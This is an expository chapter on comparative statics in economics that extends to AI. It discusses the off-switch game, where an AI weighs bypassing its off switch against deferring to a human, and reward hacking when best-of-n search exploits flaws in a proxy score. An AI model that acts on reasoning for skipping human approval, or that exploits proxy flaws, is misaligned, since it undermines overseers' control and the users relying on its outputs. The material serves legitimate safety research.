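An activity can also shrink because supermodularity fails. Suppose a workshop has ten operators, each running one machine at a time. A basic machine rents for 1 a week and lets an operator make 1 unit of output. A better machine rents for 3 and lets an operator make 2. The workshop can rent machines for part of a week, and it wants as much output as its budget allows.

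| Budget | Basic machines | Better machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 30 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Up to a budget of 10, the workshop is short of money, so it buys basic machines, which give more output per unit spent. Above 10, it is short of operators and can make more only by replacing basic machines with better ones. Each replacement costs an extra 2 and adds 1 unit of output. Basic machines are therefore normal goods up to a budget of 10 and inferior goods from 10 to 30.

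With x basic machines and y better ones, output is min(y, 10) + min(x + y, 10), which is concave. It is not supermodular, because a basic machine adds 1 when an operator is idle but nothing when all ten operators have better machines. The reversal also depends on prices. If a better machine cost 1.5, it would give more output for the money than a basic one, and the workshop would never rent basic machines.

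### The exact condition for normal activities

*Supplement to “The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems”* (Quah, 2007) gives a test for two activities, based on how much of one the agent would give up for the other. The second activity is normal if an agent with more of the first, and the same amount of the second, would give up less of the second for a little more of the first. Basic machines fail this test. While some operators are idle, the workshop would give up two basic machines for one better machine, but once it has more machines than operators, it would give up a spare basic machine for nothing.

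Bilancini and Boncinelli (2010), in *Preferences and normal goods*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for an activity to grow with the agent's budget. The condition covers any number of activities and uses first and second derivatives of the payoff. It requires a smooth payoff with strictly curved indifference curves. Dziewulski and Quah (2024), in *Comparative statics with linear objectives*, remove the smoothness requirement by looking at the cheapest plan that reaches a given payoff and asking whether each activity in that plan grows as the target payoff rises. A richer agent reaches a higher payoff, so an activity that grows with the target also grows with the budget.

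Their condition concerns any plan a that reaches a payoff q and any plan b that reaches a higher payoff q′. There must be a plan c that reaches q and a plan e that reaches q′ such that

a + b = c + e, c ≤ b and a ≤ e.

To see why this condition is sufficient, let a and b be the cheapest plans that reach their targets. Then c costs at least as much as a, and e costs at least as much as b. Since c and e together cost the same as a and b together, c must cost exactly as much as a, and e exactly as much as b. So e is also a cheapest way to reach q′, and it contains at least as much of every activity as a. The condition is also necessary for every activity to be normal at all prices, provided that the payoff is continuous, mixtures of two plans are never worse than both, and the agent can always gain from some small change in its plan.

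This condition covers some payoffs that Quah's earlier one excludes. In the 2021 version of the paper, Dziewulski and Quah give the example min(x₁, x₂ + x₃), where each unit of the first activity needs support from a unit of either the second or the third. The plans (5, 0, 5) and (6, 6, 0) reach payoffs of 5 and 6. The plans (5, 5, 0) and (6, 1, 5) reach the same payoffs, have the same sum as the first pair, and satisfy the two inequalities. The second and third activities are perfect substitutes, yet all three are normal. Doubling any plan doubles its payoff, so an agent whose budget doubles can double everything it does, whereas the workshop, which also chooses between substitutes, can't double its operators.

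### Purchases that come in whole units

An agent that has to buy whole units may be unable to move part of one plan to another. *Directional Monotone Comparative Statics* (Barthel and Sabarwal, 2017) shows that Quah's comparison still works for two activities in whole units if the increase in the budget is a multiple of both prices. Suppose a saw costs 1 and is worth 2, a kiln costs 2 and is worth 3, and the agent can use at most one of each. With a budget of 1 it buys the saw, with 2 it buys only the kiln, and with 3 it buys both. The agent keeps the saw when its budget rises from 1 to 3, an increase of 2, which is a multiple of both prices, but drops it when the budget rises from 1 to 2, an increase of 1, which is not a multiple of the kiln's price.

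This restriction is not enough when there are three activities in whole units. In Barthel and Sabarwal's counterexample, every price is 1, the budgets are 1 and 2, and the plans are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Quah's comparison would require moving half a unit of both the second and the third activity, which is impossible in whole units.

They also state that the result extends to any number of divisible activities alongside at most two that come in whole units. That claim is too broad. Suppose the agent can hire a saw for any part of a day, buy a kiln, and buy any amount of fuel up to a full load. A full day of sawing, the kiln and a full load of fuel each cost 1. A day of sawing is worth 2. The kiln is worth 3 with a full load, proportionally less with less fuel, and nothing without any. Only the kiln comes in whole units, and the payoff meets their conditions. But with a budget of 1 the agent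 hires the saw, and with a budget of 2 it buys the kiln and fuel instead, because the kiln and its fuel act as a single purchase costing 2.

### More money or a cheaper activity

An agent may also become more capable by learning to do one activity using fewer resources. This changes its choices in two ways. The substitution effect is the change it would make if its budget were cut just enough to leave it as well off as before. The income effect is the further change it makes when the cut is reversed, which is the same as the effect of a larger budget.

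When the freelance translator's pay rises, the substitution effect lengthens her week and the income effect shortens it, so the change in her hours depends on which is larger. With no savings and the payoff −1/(w + i) − i/(1600s), where income i and hourly pay s are both in tens of euros, she worked 40 hours a week at ten euros an hour and 20 hours at forty. If she had to hand over 1,600 euros a week at the higher rate, she would work 60 hours, keep 800 euros and be exactly as well off as before the rise. The substitution effect therefore adds 20 hours. The income effect of letting her keep the 1,600 euros removes 40, because with more money she chooses more free time. In the version with a logarithm and an inheritance, the substitution effect adds about 55 hours to her original 30 and the income effect removes about 48, so she works longer than before.

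The substitution effect never reduces the activity that has become cheaper. If the activity is normal, the income effect doesn't reduce it either, so the agent does at least as much of it as before. If it is inferior, the income effect reduces it, which works against the substitution effect. Suppose the workshop has a budget of 20 and learns to run basic machines for 0.5 each instead of 1. Its old plan, with five machines of each kind, now costs 2.5 less, which is exactly enough to replace one basic machine with a better one. The workshop makes that replacement, so the lower cost of basic machines leads it to use four of them instead of five.

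The result changes if the workshop has no fixed budget, sells each unit for 2.2 and maximises profit. When basic machines cost 1, each unit beyond the tenth costs an extra 2, so the workshop makes 20 units with ten better machines. When basic machines cost 0.5, each unit beyond the tenth costs an extra 2.5, so it makes 10 units with ten basic machines. The lower price leads it to use more basic machines but make half as much output. Dziewulski and Quah prove that a fall in an input's price never lowers output, whatever the firm's revenue function, if and only if that input is normal.

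When one activity starts to take fewer resources per unit, the agent may also do more or less of its other activities, depending on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose an agent has 12 units of a resource to divide between activities x and y. Each unit of y takes 1 unit of the resource, and the amount needed for each unit of x falls from 4 to 1. The table gives the best choices for three payoffs.

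| Payoff | x before and after | y before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2√x + 2√y | 0.6 → 6 | 9.6 → 6 |
| ln x + ln y | 1.5 → 6 | 6 → 6 |
| −1/x − 1/y | 2 → 6 | 4 → 6 |

For all three payoffs, doubling the budget at fixed prices doubles both activities. But learning to do x more cheaply reduces y in the first case, leaves it unchanged in the second and raises it in the third. Quah explains that in the first case, the marginal value of x falls by less than one per cent when x grows by one per cent, so the agent spends more in total on x after it becomes cheaper. That leaves less for the other activities, which shrink because they are normal. With the third payoff, marginal value falls by more than one per cent, so the agent spends less on x and has more left for y.

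### Predicting a single activity

An observer can predict some effects of a larger budget while knowing very little about the agent's payoff. If the agent changes its plan, the new plan must have exceeded the old budget, barring ties, because otherwise the agent would have chosen it already. If the agent always spends its whole budget and the resources needed per unit of each activity stay the same, at least one activity must grow. The observer cannot infer from these facts alone which activity will grow, or whether a particular one will continue.

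To predict how extra money will change a single activity, the observer needs to know what else the agent could do with the money. The agent may do less of the activity if a more expensive substitute makes better use of something the agent can't buy more of, such as the workshop's operators, or if the extra money makes a large purchase just affordable. Broader categories can be easier to predict. As the workshop's budget grows, its number of basic machines rises and then falls, but its total number of machines rises to ten and stays there.

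Records of past choices can help predict what an agent will do with more resources. *Normality of demand in a two-goods setting* (Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, 2016) gives a test of whether a finite set of prices and purchases is consistent with one or both goods being normal. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Normal Goods* (Cherchye and colleagues, 2020) assumes that some goods are normal and obtains considerably tighter bounds on the cost of living from US household data. But a record from small budgets can miss a reversal at larger ones. An observer who watched the workshop spend up to 10 would see it rent more basic machines after every increase, but would not see better machines replace them at larger budgets.

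## When the agent knows more or can afford more risk

The workshop knew what each machine would produce, but an agent often has to choose before it knows the state of the world, meaning the facts that determine how its choice will turn out. If the agent averages its payoffs over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities, its choice can reverse as its capability grows, even if that would never happen when it knew the state.

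Suppose an agent with capability t > 0 can launch a project that earns 2t if it works and loses 1 + t² if it fails. A more capable agent runs the project on a larger scale, so it has more to gain and more to lose. An agent certain of success would launch at any t, and an agent certain of failure never would, so single crossing holds trivially in each state. But if the project works with probability 0.6, the average gain from launching is 1.2t − 0.4(1 + t²), which is positive only when t is between about 0.38 and 2.62, so the agent launches at middling capability but not when it is weaker or stronger.

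An average of functions that never change sign can itself change sign any number of times. Quah and Strulovici give the example of sin(t) + 2, which is always positive, and −2. The sum of these two functions is sin(t), which changes sign infinitely often.

### When the average keeps single crossing

Averaging across states preserves increasing differences, because a weighted sum of gains that never fall as t grows can't fall either. The project lacks increasing differences, since its loss in the bad state grows with t. Averaging preserves single crossing only under an extra condition, which Quah and Strulovici call signed-ratio monotonicity. If moving to a higher option gains f(t) in one state and loses l(t) in the other, the ratio l(t)/f(t) must never rise as t grows.

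The agent moves up when the odds of the good state, its probability divided by that of the bad state, exceed this ratio. For the project, the ratio is (1 + t²)/(2t), which falls until t = 1 and rises afterwards, while the odds stay at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the ratio never rises, an agent that moves up at some capability level also moves up at every higher level. If it rises between two levels, an agent whose odds lie between its two values moves up at the lower level and refuses at the higher one. So a prediction that holds whatever the probabilities are requires the condition that the ratio never rises.

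With more than two states, it is enough that every pair of states passes the test. Each pair has to be checked separately, because two functions can each pass with a third and still fail with each other. For example, if t can be any number, t³ and e^(−t) each pass with t² + 1. But they fail with each other, because their sum falls from about 23 at t = −5 to about −7 at t = −3, then rises to about 2 at t = −1.

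### When capability changes the odds

More capability may make good states more likely without changing the payoff in each state, but even this does not guarantee that the agent does more. Suppose entering a market loses 2 if demand is low, gains 3 if it is moderate and gains 1 if it is high, because high demand attracts rivals. A weak agent expects low, moderate and high demand with probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent. Its average gain is 0.3, so it enters. A stronger agent advertises better and faces probabilities of 50, 10 and 40 per cent. Its average gain is −0.3, so it stays out, although it is at least as likely as the weak agent to get demand at or above any given level.

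Athey (2002), in *Monotone Comparative Statics under Uncertainty*, showed that this cannot happen when the probabilities are log-supermodular. A positive function is log-supermodular if its logarithm is supermodular. When the state is a single number, this means that for any two states, the ratio of the higher state's probability to the lower state's never falls as t grows. In the market example, the ratio of the probability of moderate demand to that of low demand fell from 0.8 to 0.2. If better advertising had instead produced probabilities of 30, 30 and 40 per cent, every such ratio would have risen, and the average gain would have been 0.7.

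Athey's result adds a condition on payoffs to this condition on probabilities. As the state improves, the gain from moving to a higher option may change sign only once, from negative to positive. The average gain then has single crossing in t. Quah and Strulovici derive this from their ratio test in a 2010 version of their paper. The average gain is the sum of each state's gain or loss multiplied by its probability. All the losing states lie below all the winning ones, so as t grows, the probability of any losing state shrinks relative to that of any winning state. The ratio of weighted loss to weighted gain therefore never rises for any such pair.

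The argument requires the state to be a single number. If the state has two parts, such as the level of demand and the price of materials, the one-dimensional result applies for each fixed price of materials. But the agent still has to average over those prices, and Quah and Strulovici point out that this second averaging can destroy single crossing again.

### How wealth changes the appetite for risk

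A richer agent can better afford to lose, but that doesn't settle whether it will risk more. Suppose an agent with wealth w can stake any amount x of it on an even-money bet, which pays x with probability p and loses x otherwise. It values final wealth according to a utility function u, and chooses x to maximise

p·u(w + x) + (1 − p)·u(w − x).

In the 1960s, the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt introduced the index of absolute risk aversion, A(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w). It measures how fast, in proportional terms, the value of an extra unit of money falls as wealth grows. At the best stake, u′(w − x)/u′(w + x) = p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms shows that the area under A between w − x and w + x must equal ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 0.405 when p is 0.6. If A falls as wealth grows, a richer agent needs a wider interval to reach the same area, so it stakes more. If A rises, a richer agent stakes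 less.

The table applies this to three agents that bet with a 0.6 probability of winning. The first has logarithmic utility, for which A(w) = 1/w. The second has constant absolute risk aversion a = 1/60. The third has the quadratic utility w − w²/240, for which A(w) = 1/(120 − w).

| Utility | Best stake | At wealth 20 | At wealth 60 | At wealth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.2w | 4 | 12 | 20 |
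| Constant absolute risk aversion | 0.203/a | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Quadratic | 0.2(120 − w) | 20 | 12 | 4 |

At a wealth of 60, the index is 1/60 for all three agents, and an observer could hardly tell them apart. Any growth in wealth makes their choices diverge. The quadratic agent stakes a fifth of the gap between its wealth and 120, the level at which more money stops being worth anything to it. If it cannot borrow, it stakes everything it has up to a wealth of 20 and progressively less beyond that, so its stake first rises with wealth and then falls.

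Economists often regard quadratic utility as unrealistic for people because it implies that the rich avoid risks that the poor would accept. It is more realistic for an agent with a limited goal, which has little reason to gamble once it has almost everything it needs. By contrast, an agent with linear utility has an index of zero and stakes its whole wealth no matter how rich it is.

The answer can also depend on what the observer measures, as with the translator's hours and earnings. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility has wealth w that it can stake and a further 60 that it cannot stake or lose. It stakes 0.2(w + 60), which is 16 when w is 20 and 32 when w is 100. The amount doubles, but the share of w that it risks drops from 80 to 32 per cent.

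Better odds, by contrast, have a predictable effect. If the agent becomes skilled enough to win with probability 0.7 instead of 0.6, the required area grows from 0.405 to 0.847, and every risk-averse agent that is free to raise its stake does so. At a wealth of 60, all three agents in the table roughly double their stakes. Athey's result applies here because a higher stake leaves the agent worse off if it loses and better off if it wins, and skill makes winning more likely.

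The ratio test also covers the effect of wealth. An agent that knew it would win would stake as much as possible at any wealth, and one that knew it would lose would stake nothing. Whether average utility has single crossing in wealth depends on the ratio of the utility lost by staking more when the bet loses to the utility gained by staking more when it wins. This ratio never rises with wealth, for any pair of stakes, exactly when A never rises.

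*Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) proves a version of this link for outcomes of any kind. One agent is more risk-averse than another if it turns down a gamble for a sure outcome whenever the other would. The paper shows that an agent becomes steadily more risk-averse as a parameter grows if and only if its ranking of sure outcomes stays the same and, for each outcome, the gains from having it instead of each of the others pass the ratio test. For money, *Outside options and risk attitude* (2025) gives the familiar equivalent, that the less risk-averse agent has a lower Arrow–Pratt index at every point.

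The result explains why the agent in Kartik and colleagues' example switches from a sure outcome to a gamble and back as θ rises from −1 to 1. The sure outcome loses value relative to the other two until θ = 0 and then regains it, so the agent becomes less risk-averse and then more so.

Greater skill can have a wealth effect. Quah and Strulovici consider how a fall in production costs affects a firm that chooses its output before it knows demand. The lower cost of each extra unit is a reason to produce more, whatever demand turns out to be. Lower costs also make the firm richer at every level of demand, which changes its attitude to risk. Output will not fall if the firm's absolute risk aversion declines with wealth and if, when demand is high, the price is higher and responds proportionally less to output. If absolute risk aversion rises with wealth, the two effects can conflict. If greater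 skill reduces only overheads, it has the same effect as extra wealth, and an agent with quadratic utility would take smaller risks.

### Better information spreads choices out

Suppose an agent chooses a level of effort x, and its payoff is θx − x²/2. The return θ is either 1 or 9, with equal probability. The best x is the average value of θ given what the agent knows. Without a forecast, the agent always chooses 5. With a forecast that is right three times in four, it chooses 7 when the forecast is 9 and 3 when the forecast is 1. With a perfect forecast, it chooses 9 or 1. Better information moves its effort further from 5 in both directions but leaves the average at 5.

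The average estimate stays the same because a rational agent cannot expect new information to move its beliefs in any particular direction. If it expected tomorrow's news to raise its estimate on average, it should already have raised the estimate today. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* starts from this property. Better information makes estimates vary more, and *Signal Orderings Based on Dispersion and the Supply of Private Information* ranks sources of information by this variability.

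An observer who sees the news the agent receives can predict more. Good news raises effort, and more reliable good news raises it further. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (Vaeth, 2025) studies an agent that sees the true state plus symmetric noise. It defines noise as more precise if it brings the agent's estimate closer to the observed signal, and further from the agent's prior belief, for every signal and every prior in a broad symmetric class that includes the normal distribution. An observer who knows only that the agent now has better data cannot tell whether it will do more or less on a given occasion.

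The average choice can change if the best action isn't proportional to the estimate. The table keeps the same two returns and the same forecasts but changes the cost of effort.

| Cost of effort | Best effort for estimate m | Without a forecast | Forecast right 3 times in 4 | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x²/2 | m | 5 | 3 or 7, average 5 | 1 or 9, average 5 |
| (2/3)x^(3/2) | m² | 25 | 9 or 49, average 29 | 1 or 81, average 41 |
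| x³/3 | √m | 2.24 | 1.73 or 2.65, average 2.19 | 1 or 3, average 2 |

When effort x costs (2/3)x^(3/2), each unit of effort costs more than the last, but the increase gets smaller as effort rises, so good news raises effort by more than bad news lowers it. When the cost is x³/3, the increase gets larger, so bad news has the larger effect.

Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno (2022) prove this pattern as a theorem in *Bayesian comparative statics*. They assume that the payoff is strictly concave in the action, that a higher state raises the gain from a higher action (complementarity), and that higher signals point to higher states. If the marginal payoff, the gain from slightly more of the action, is convex in the action and the complementarity does not weaken at higher actions, better information makes actions more dispersed and does not lower their average. If the marginal payoff is concave in the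 action and the complementarity does not strengthen at higher actions, better information makes actions more dispersed and does not raise their average. Quadratic payoffs meet both sets of conditions, so the average action stays the same.

"Better" here means that the signal and the state move together more closely, so low signals are stronger evidence of low states. Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno prove that no broader definition would work, because any change that is not an improvement in this sense fails to spread out actions in the predicted way for some payoff in the class. They also show that both predictions can fail for an agent whose best action is neither a convex nor concave function of its beliefs. Yes-or-no decisions are similar, which is why a forecast could raise or lower how often the agent bought insurance, depending on the price of the insurance.

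In one of their applications, an investor divides wealth between cash and shares, whose average return is known but whose volatility is not. Under certain conditions on how the investor's aversion to risk changes with wealth, better information about volatility makes the investment in shares more variable and, on average, at least as large. The investment varies more because the investor buys more shares after learning that the market is calm and fewer after learning that it is turbulent.

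### Information and the decision to defer

Free information never lowers the best average payoff an agent can get, but it can change whether the agent lets someone else decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this choice for an AI system that tries to maximise a human's payoff without knowing exactly what the human wants. The AI is considering an action worth U to the human, who knows U. It can take the action at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to approve it or switch the AI off.

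Suppose U is 4 with probability q and −4 otherwise. If the human never errs, waiting is worth 4q on average, because the human blocks the action whenever it is harmful. Acting at once is worth 8q − 4. When q is 0.75, waiting is worth 3 and acting is worth 2. When q is 0.95, waiting is worth 3.8 and acting is worth 3.6. In general, the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is the smaller of the average harm the human would prevent and the average benefit the human would let through. This advantage is never negative, so an AI facing a human who never errs has no reason to disable its off switch, but it shrinks to zero as the AI becomes certain of what the human wants.

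That matters once the human can make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs more often when less is at stake. In the example, 4 is at stake either way, so the human has a single error rate e. Waiting is now worth 4(q − e) and is the best choice only when q is between e and 1 − e, so the AI defers when it is more likely than the human to be wrong. They illustrate this with a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

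Better information spreads beliefs out, so it often moves them outside this range. Suppose the error rate is 0.1 and an AI starts with q at 0.75, so it waits. If new data raise its belief to 0.95 three times in four and lower it to 0.15 otherwise, it acts without asking whenever its belief rises. But an AI that starts at 0.95, and so never waits, might get data that lower its belief to 0.6 about one time in ten and raise it to 0.99 otherwise, in which case it waits about one time in ten. With perfect information neither AI ever waits, so the more confident AI defers more at first and then less as its information improves.

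In these examples, the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The human and the AI each see only part of the state, and they follow whichever pair of policies gives the highest average payoff. If the human's observations already contain everything useful in the AI's, the AI can always wait without loss. If the AI's observations contain everything useful in the human's, it never needs to wait. Between these extremes, deference doesn't always increase as the human learns more or the AI learns less.

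In one of their examples, an AI helps delete files on a computer whose operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Another program has written either type A or type B code for the job. All six combinations are equally likely. The AI sees the type of code but not the version of the operating system. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

| Version | Type A | Type B |
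|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2. For versions beginning with 1, running the code loses on average with either type, so the human blocks it, but approves it for version 2.0. The AI then does best by always waiting for the human's decision. The code runs only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If the AI ran type A code without asking, it would get 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 from that column instead of 3.

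If the human can now see the full version number and the AI still always waits, the human will block the code on version 1.0 and approve it on the other two, for an average payoff of 7/6. They can do better if the AI runs type A code without asking and waits only with type B. The type A column then yields 1 − 2 + 3 = 2, instead of the 1 it yields with waiting, and the type B column still yields 3 + 3 = 6. The average payoff rises to 8/6, so giving the human more information leads the AI to defer half as often.

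Garber and colleagues explain the result by looking at which combinations the code runs in. With the full version number, the pair can run the code in every case except the one that loses 5, which they could not do before. Reaching this better set requires less waiting here, though in other problems a newly reachable set requires more.

Taking information away from the AI can also reduce deference. In another example, an AI decides whether to try to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert and knows which, while the AI sees whether there are few, some or many bugs, each equally likely. For a novice, the attempt is worth 2 if there are few bugs, 3 if there are some and 4 if there are many. For an expert, the values are −4, −1 and 2. The AI's best policy is to wait if there are few or some bugs and go ahead if there are many, for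 an average payoff of 11/6. If the AI can't tell some bugs from many, its best policy is to wait only when there are few. The average payoff falls to 5/3, and the AI waits in one case out of three instead of two.

These examples prove that such reversals can happen, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they do. Their model also assumes that the two sides share a goal, that asking carries no penalty and that they interact only once. The reversals do not depend on sophisticated coordination, since they persist when the human ignores what the AI's decision to ask reveals. In that case, giving the human better information can even lower the payoff, because the human may use it in a way that fits badly with what the AI knows.

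If the AI can send enough distinct messages before anyone acts, the problem disappears, because the AI can report everything it has seen and wait. But a more limited channel can make the AI less likely to wait than if it couldn't communicate at all. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the AI has three possible observations. With only one message available, which conveys nothing, the AI always waits. With two, the game's numbers can be chosen to make the probability that it waits as small as one likes. With three, it can always wait again.

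## When the agent searches harder or looks further ahead

More computing power can help an agent find a best option more often, even if its best-choice set stays the same.

### Searching harder for the best option

The softmax rule is a common model of imperfect search. The agent picks an option worth u with a probability p that is proportional to e^(λu), where λ is its precision. When λ is zero it picks at random, and as λ grows it becomes almost certain to pick the best option. Each option's probability changes with precision at the rate

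dp/dλ = p·(u − ū),

where ū is the average utility of the agent's choices at that precision. An option therefore gains probability while it is better than the average and loses probability while it is worse.

The average rises with precision too, at a rate equal to the variance of utility across the agent's choices. The best option is always above the average, so its probability keeps rising. A middling option may start above the average, but the average eventually rises past it, and its probability falls from then on. The table gives the probabilities for three options worth 0, 3 and 4.

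| Precision λ | Option worth 0 | Option worth 3 | Option worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.171 | 0.363 | 0.466 |
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.265 | 0.721 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.119 | 0.881 |

The middle option's share peaks when λ is about 0.27, when ū reaches 3. The share rises much more if most of the options are bad. With another 97 options worth 0, the share of the option worth 3 climbs from 1 per cent to 15 per cent before it starts to fall. An observer who saw only the climb could easily mistake this option for the agent's goal.

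The reversal disappears if the observer ranks the options by the agent's own utility. The odds of picking a better option over a worse one grow with precision, so the probability of picking an option with at least a given utility never falls. But an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal has to track some other feature, such as how much energy each option uses. The average of any such feature changes with precision at a rate equal to the feature's covariance with utility, which is positive for energy if the options that use more of it tend to be better. Since the covariance depends on how often the agent currently picks each option, its sign can change as the search improves.

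### Searching with an imperfect score

So far the agent has searched for what it values, but often it can only search for a high score on a proxy, an imperfect measure of the true value. Suppose the three options have proxy scores of 0, 3 and 4 but true values of 0, 3 and 1. As precision rises from 0 to 0.5 and then to 2, the average proxy score rises from 2.33 to 3.34 and then to 3.88. The average true value rises from 1.33 to 1.62, then falls to 1.24. It starts to fall when the covariance between proxy score and true value, weighted by the agent's choice probabilities, reaches zero.

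Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to search with a proxy. A language model produces n candidate answers to a question, a second model gives each a proxy score, and the system keeps the highest-scoring answer. An extra candidate can't lower the highest score, so the winner's average proxy score never falls as n grows. The winner's average position in the proxy's ranking of all possible candidates is n/(n + 1), which is the 50th percentile for one candidate and the 80th for four.

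In the next example, a candidate's true value equals its proxy percentile, written as a number from 0 to 1, except that the top 5 per cent of candidates score so highly because of a flaw in the proxy and have a true value of 0.

| Candidates n | Average proxy percentile | Chance that the winner exploits the flaw | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 80 | 19% | 0.62 |
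| 10 | 91 | 40% | 0.52 |
| 50 | 98 | 92% | 0.07 |

With four candidates, the system usually avoids the flaw and picks a good answer. With 50, at least one candidate almost always exploits the flaw, and the system picks that one.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this kind of decline in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models to imitate its comparisons of pairs of answers, then used the gold model to score the answers that each proxy selected.

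They measured the amount of search by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual output. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the average gold score relative to an unselected answer was close to

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. This score rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000. They found a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula, when they used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to produce answers that the proxy scores highly.

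Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to better gold scores. A language model with 6 billion parameters wrote better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. In these experiments, the useful amount of search depended much more on the quality of the proxy than on the ability of the model that wrote the answers.

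### Which shapes are possible

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) tried to prove that, as search increases, the true value can switch between rising and falling at most once. They describe each candidate by its proxy percentile u and assume that the true value is bounded. They also assume that more search always raises the odds of selecting a higher percentile over a lower one, and that the proportional change in a candidate's probability increases smoothly with its percentile. Best-of-n meets these conditions because it selects percentile u with probability density nu^(n−1).

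Their theorem allows four shapes. The average true value may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall "reward hacking" and the fall and rise "reward grokking". In the case of reward hacking, the hacking threshold is the amount of search beyond which more search lowers the true value. If v(u) is the true value at percentile u, the threshold for best-of-n solves

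∫ v(u)(1 + n ln u)u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative for percentiles below e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so extra candidates move probability from the lower percentiles to the higher ones. When n is 4, the dividing line is about the 78th percentile. The threshold is the number of candidates at which the loss from one group exactly offsets the gain from the other. In the example with a flaw in the top 5 per cent, it is just below four.

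The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose a candidate is worth 1 if it lies between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 1 per cent, and 0 otherwise. The average true value is then 0.31 with one candidate, 0.42 with three, 0.18 with 15 and 0.63 with 100, so it rises, falls and rises again. The proof relies on a result about how often an average can change sign. That result requires the function being averaged to stay fixed, but the function in the proof changes with the amount of search.

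For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if the true value changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises. If the true value rises and then falls with the percentile, the average true value of the selected candidate also rises and then falls as n grows, or falls from the start if the turn comes early enough. With enough search, the selected candidate almost always comes from the very top of the proxy ranking, so a proxy that is reliable on typical candidates can still lead to a poor choice when the search is powerful.

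The proxy score keeps rising past the threshold, so an agent can't find the threshold by watching the score. Khalaf and colleagues estimate it from a sample of candidates whose true value is known. They also test a softer selection rule, which draws n candidates and picks among them by the softmax rule instead of always taking the one with the highest proxy score. In a simulation with 60,000 answers, where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5 per cent, the tuned softer rule obtained about 10 per cent more true value than best-of-n once n reached about 50. When a proxy disagreed with the true value throughout, the best setting was to ignore the proxy.

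### Why random error is not enough

It might seem that selection declines in quality simply because it favours candidates whose scores happen to be too high. Gao and colleagues show that this kind of luck need not cause a decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Then the expected true value of a candidate rises in a straight line with its proxy score, with a slope of

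variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, a candidate that scores 4 points above average has an expected true value 2 points above average. The winner tends to be worse than its score, but higher-scoring candidates are still better on average, so more search still helps. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore have another cause, such as noise with a different distribution or answers that score highly for reasons unrelated to quality.

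How much search a proxy can support also depends on how much data it has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true value over the model's usual output. If true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most

σ√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data, and p is the probability that a given answer is relevant to the question at hand.

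The term with M comes from counting answers. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the agent has no evidence about any others. If the comparisons cover k relevant answers, even an agent that could always identify the best one would gain only about σ√(2 ln k). Beyond a certain point, extra search doesn't help because the comparisons contain no more information for the agent to use.

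Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true value that selection reached grew roughly in line with √(ln M). When the comparisons contained no errors, this curve accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation, but for the smallest proxy a curve in ln M fitted almost as well. This growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40 per cent.

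They conclude that the divergence K should grow in line with ln(pM). If K grows more slowly, the agent leaves some of the information in its data unused, and if K grows faster, the agent risks exploiting the proxy's errors. A better-informed proxy lets the agent benefit from more search, so computing power and information are complements here.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another remedy is to lower the scores of answers that look unusual, because the proxy has had little training on answers like them. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce the proxy's internal representation of typical answers. The network makes larger errors on answers unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the proxy score, which lowers the rank of those answers.

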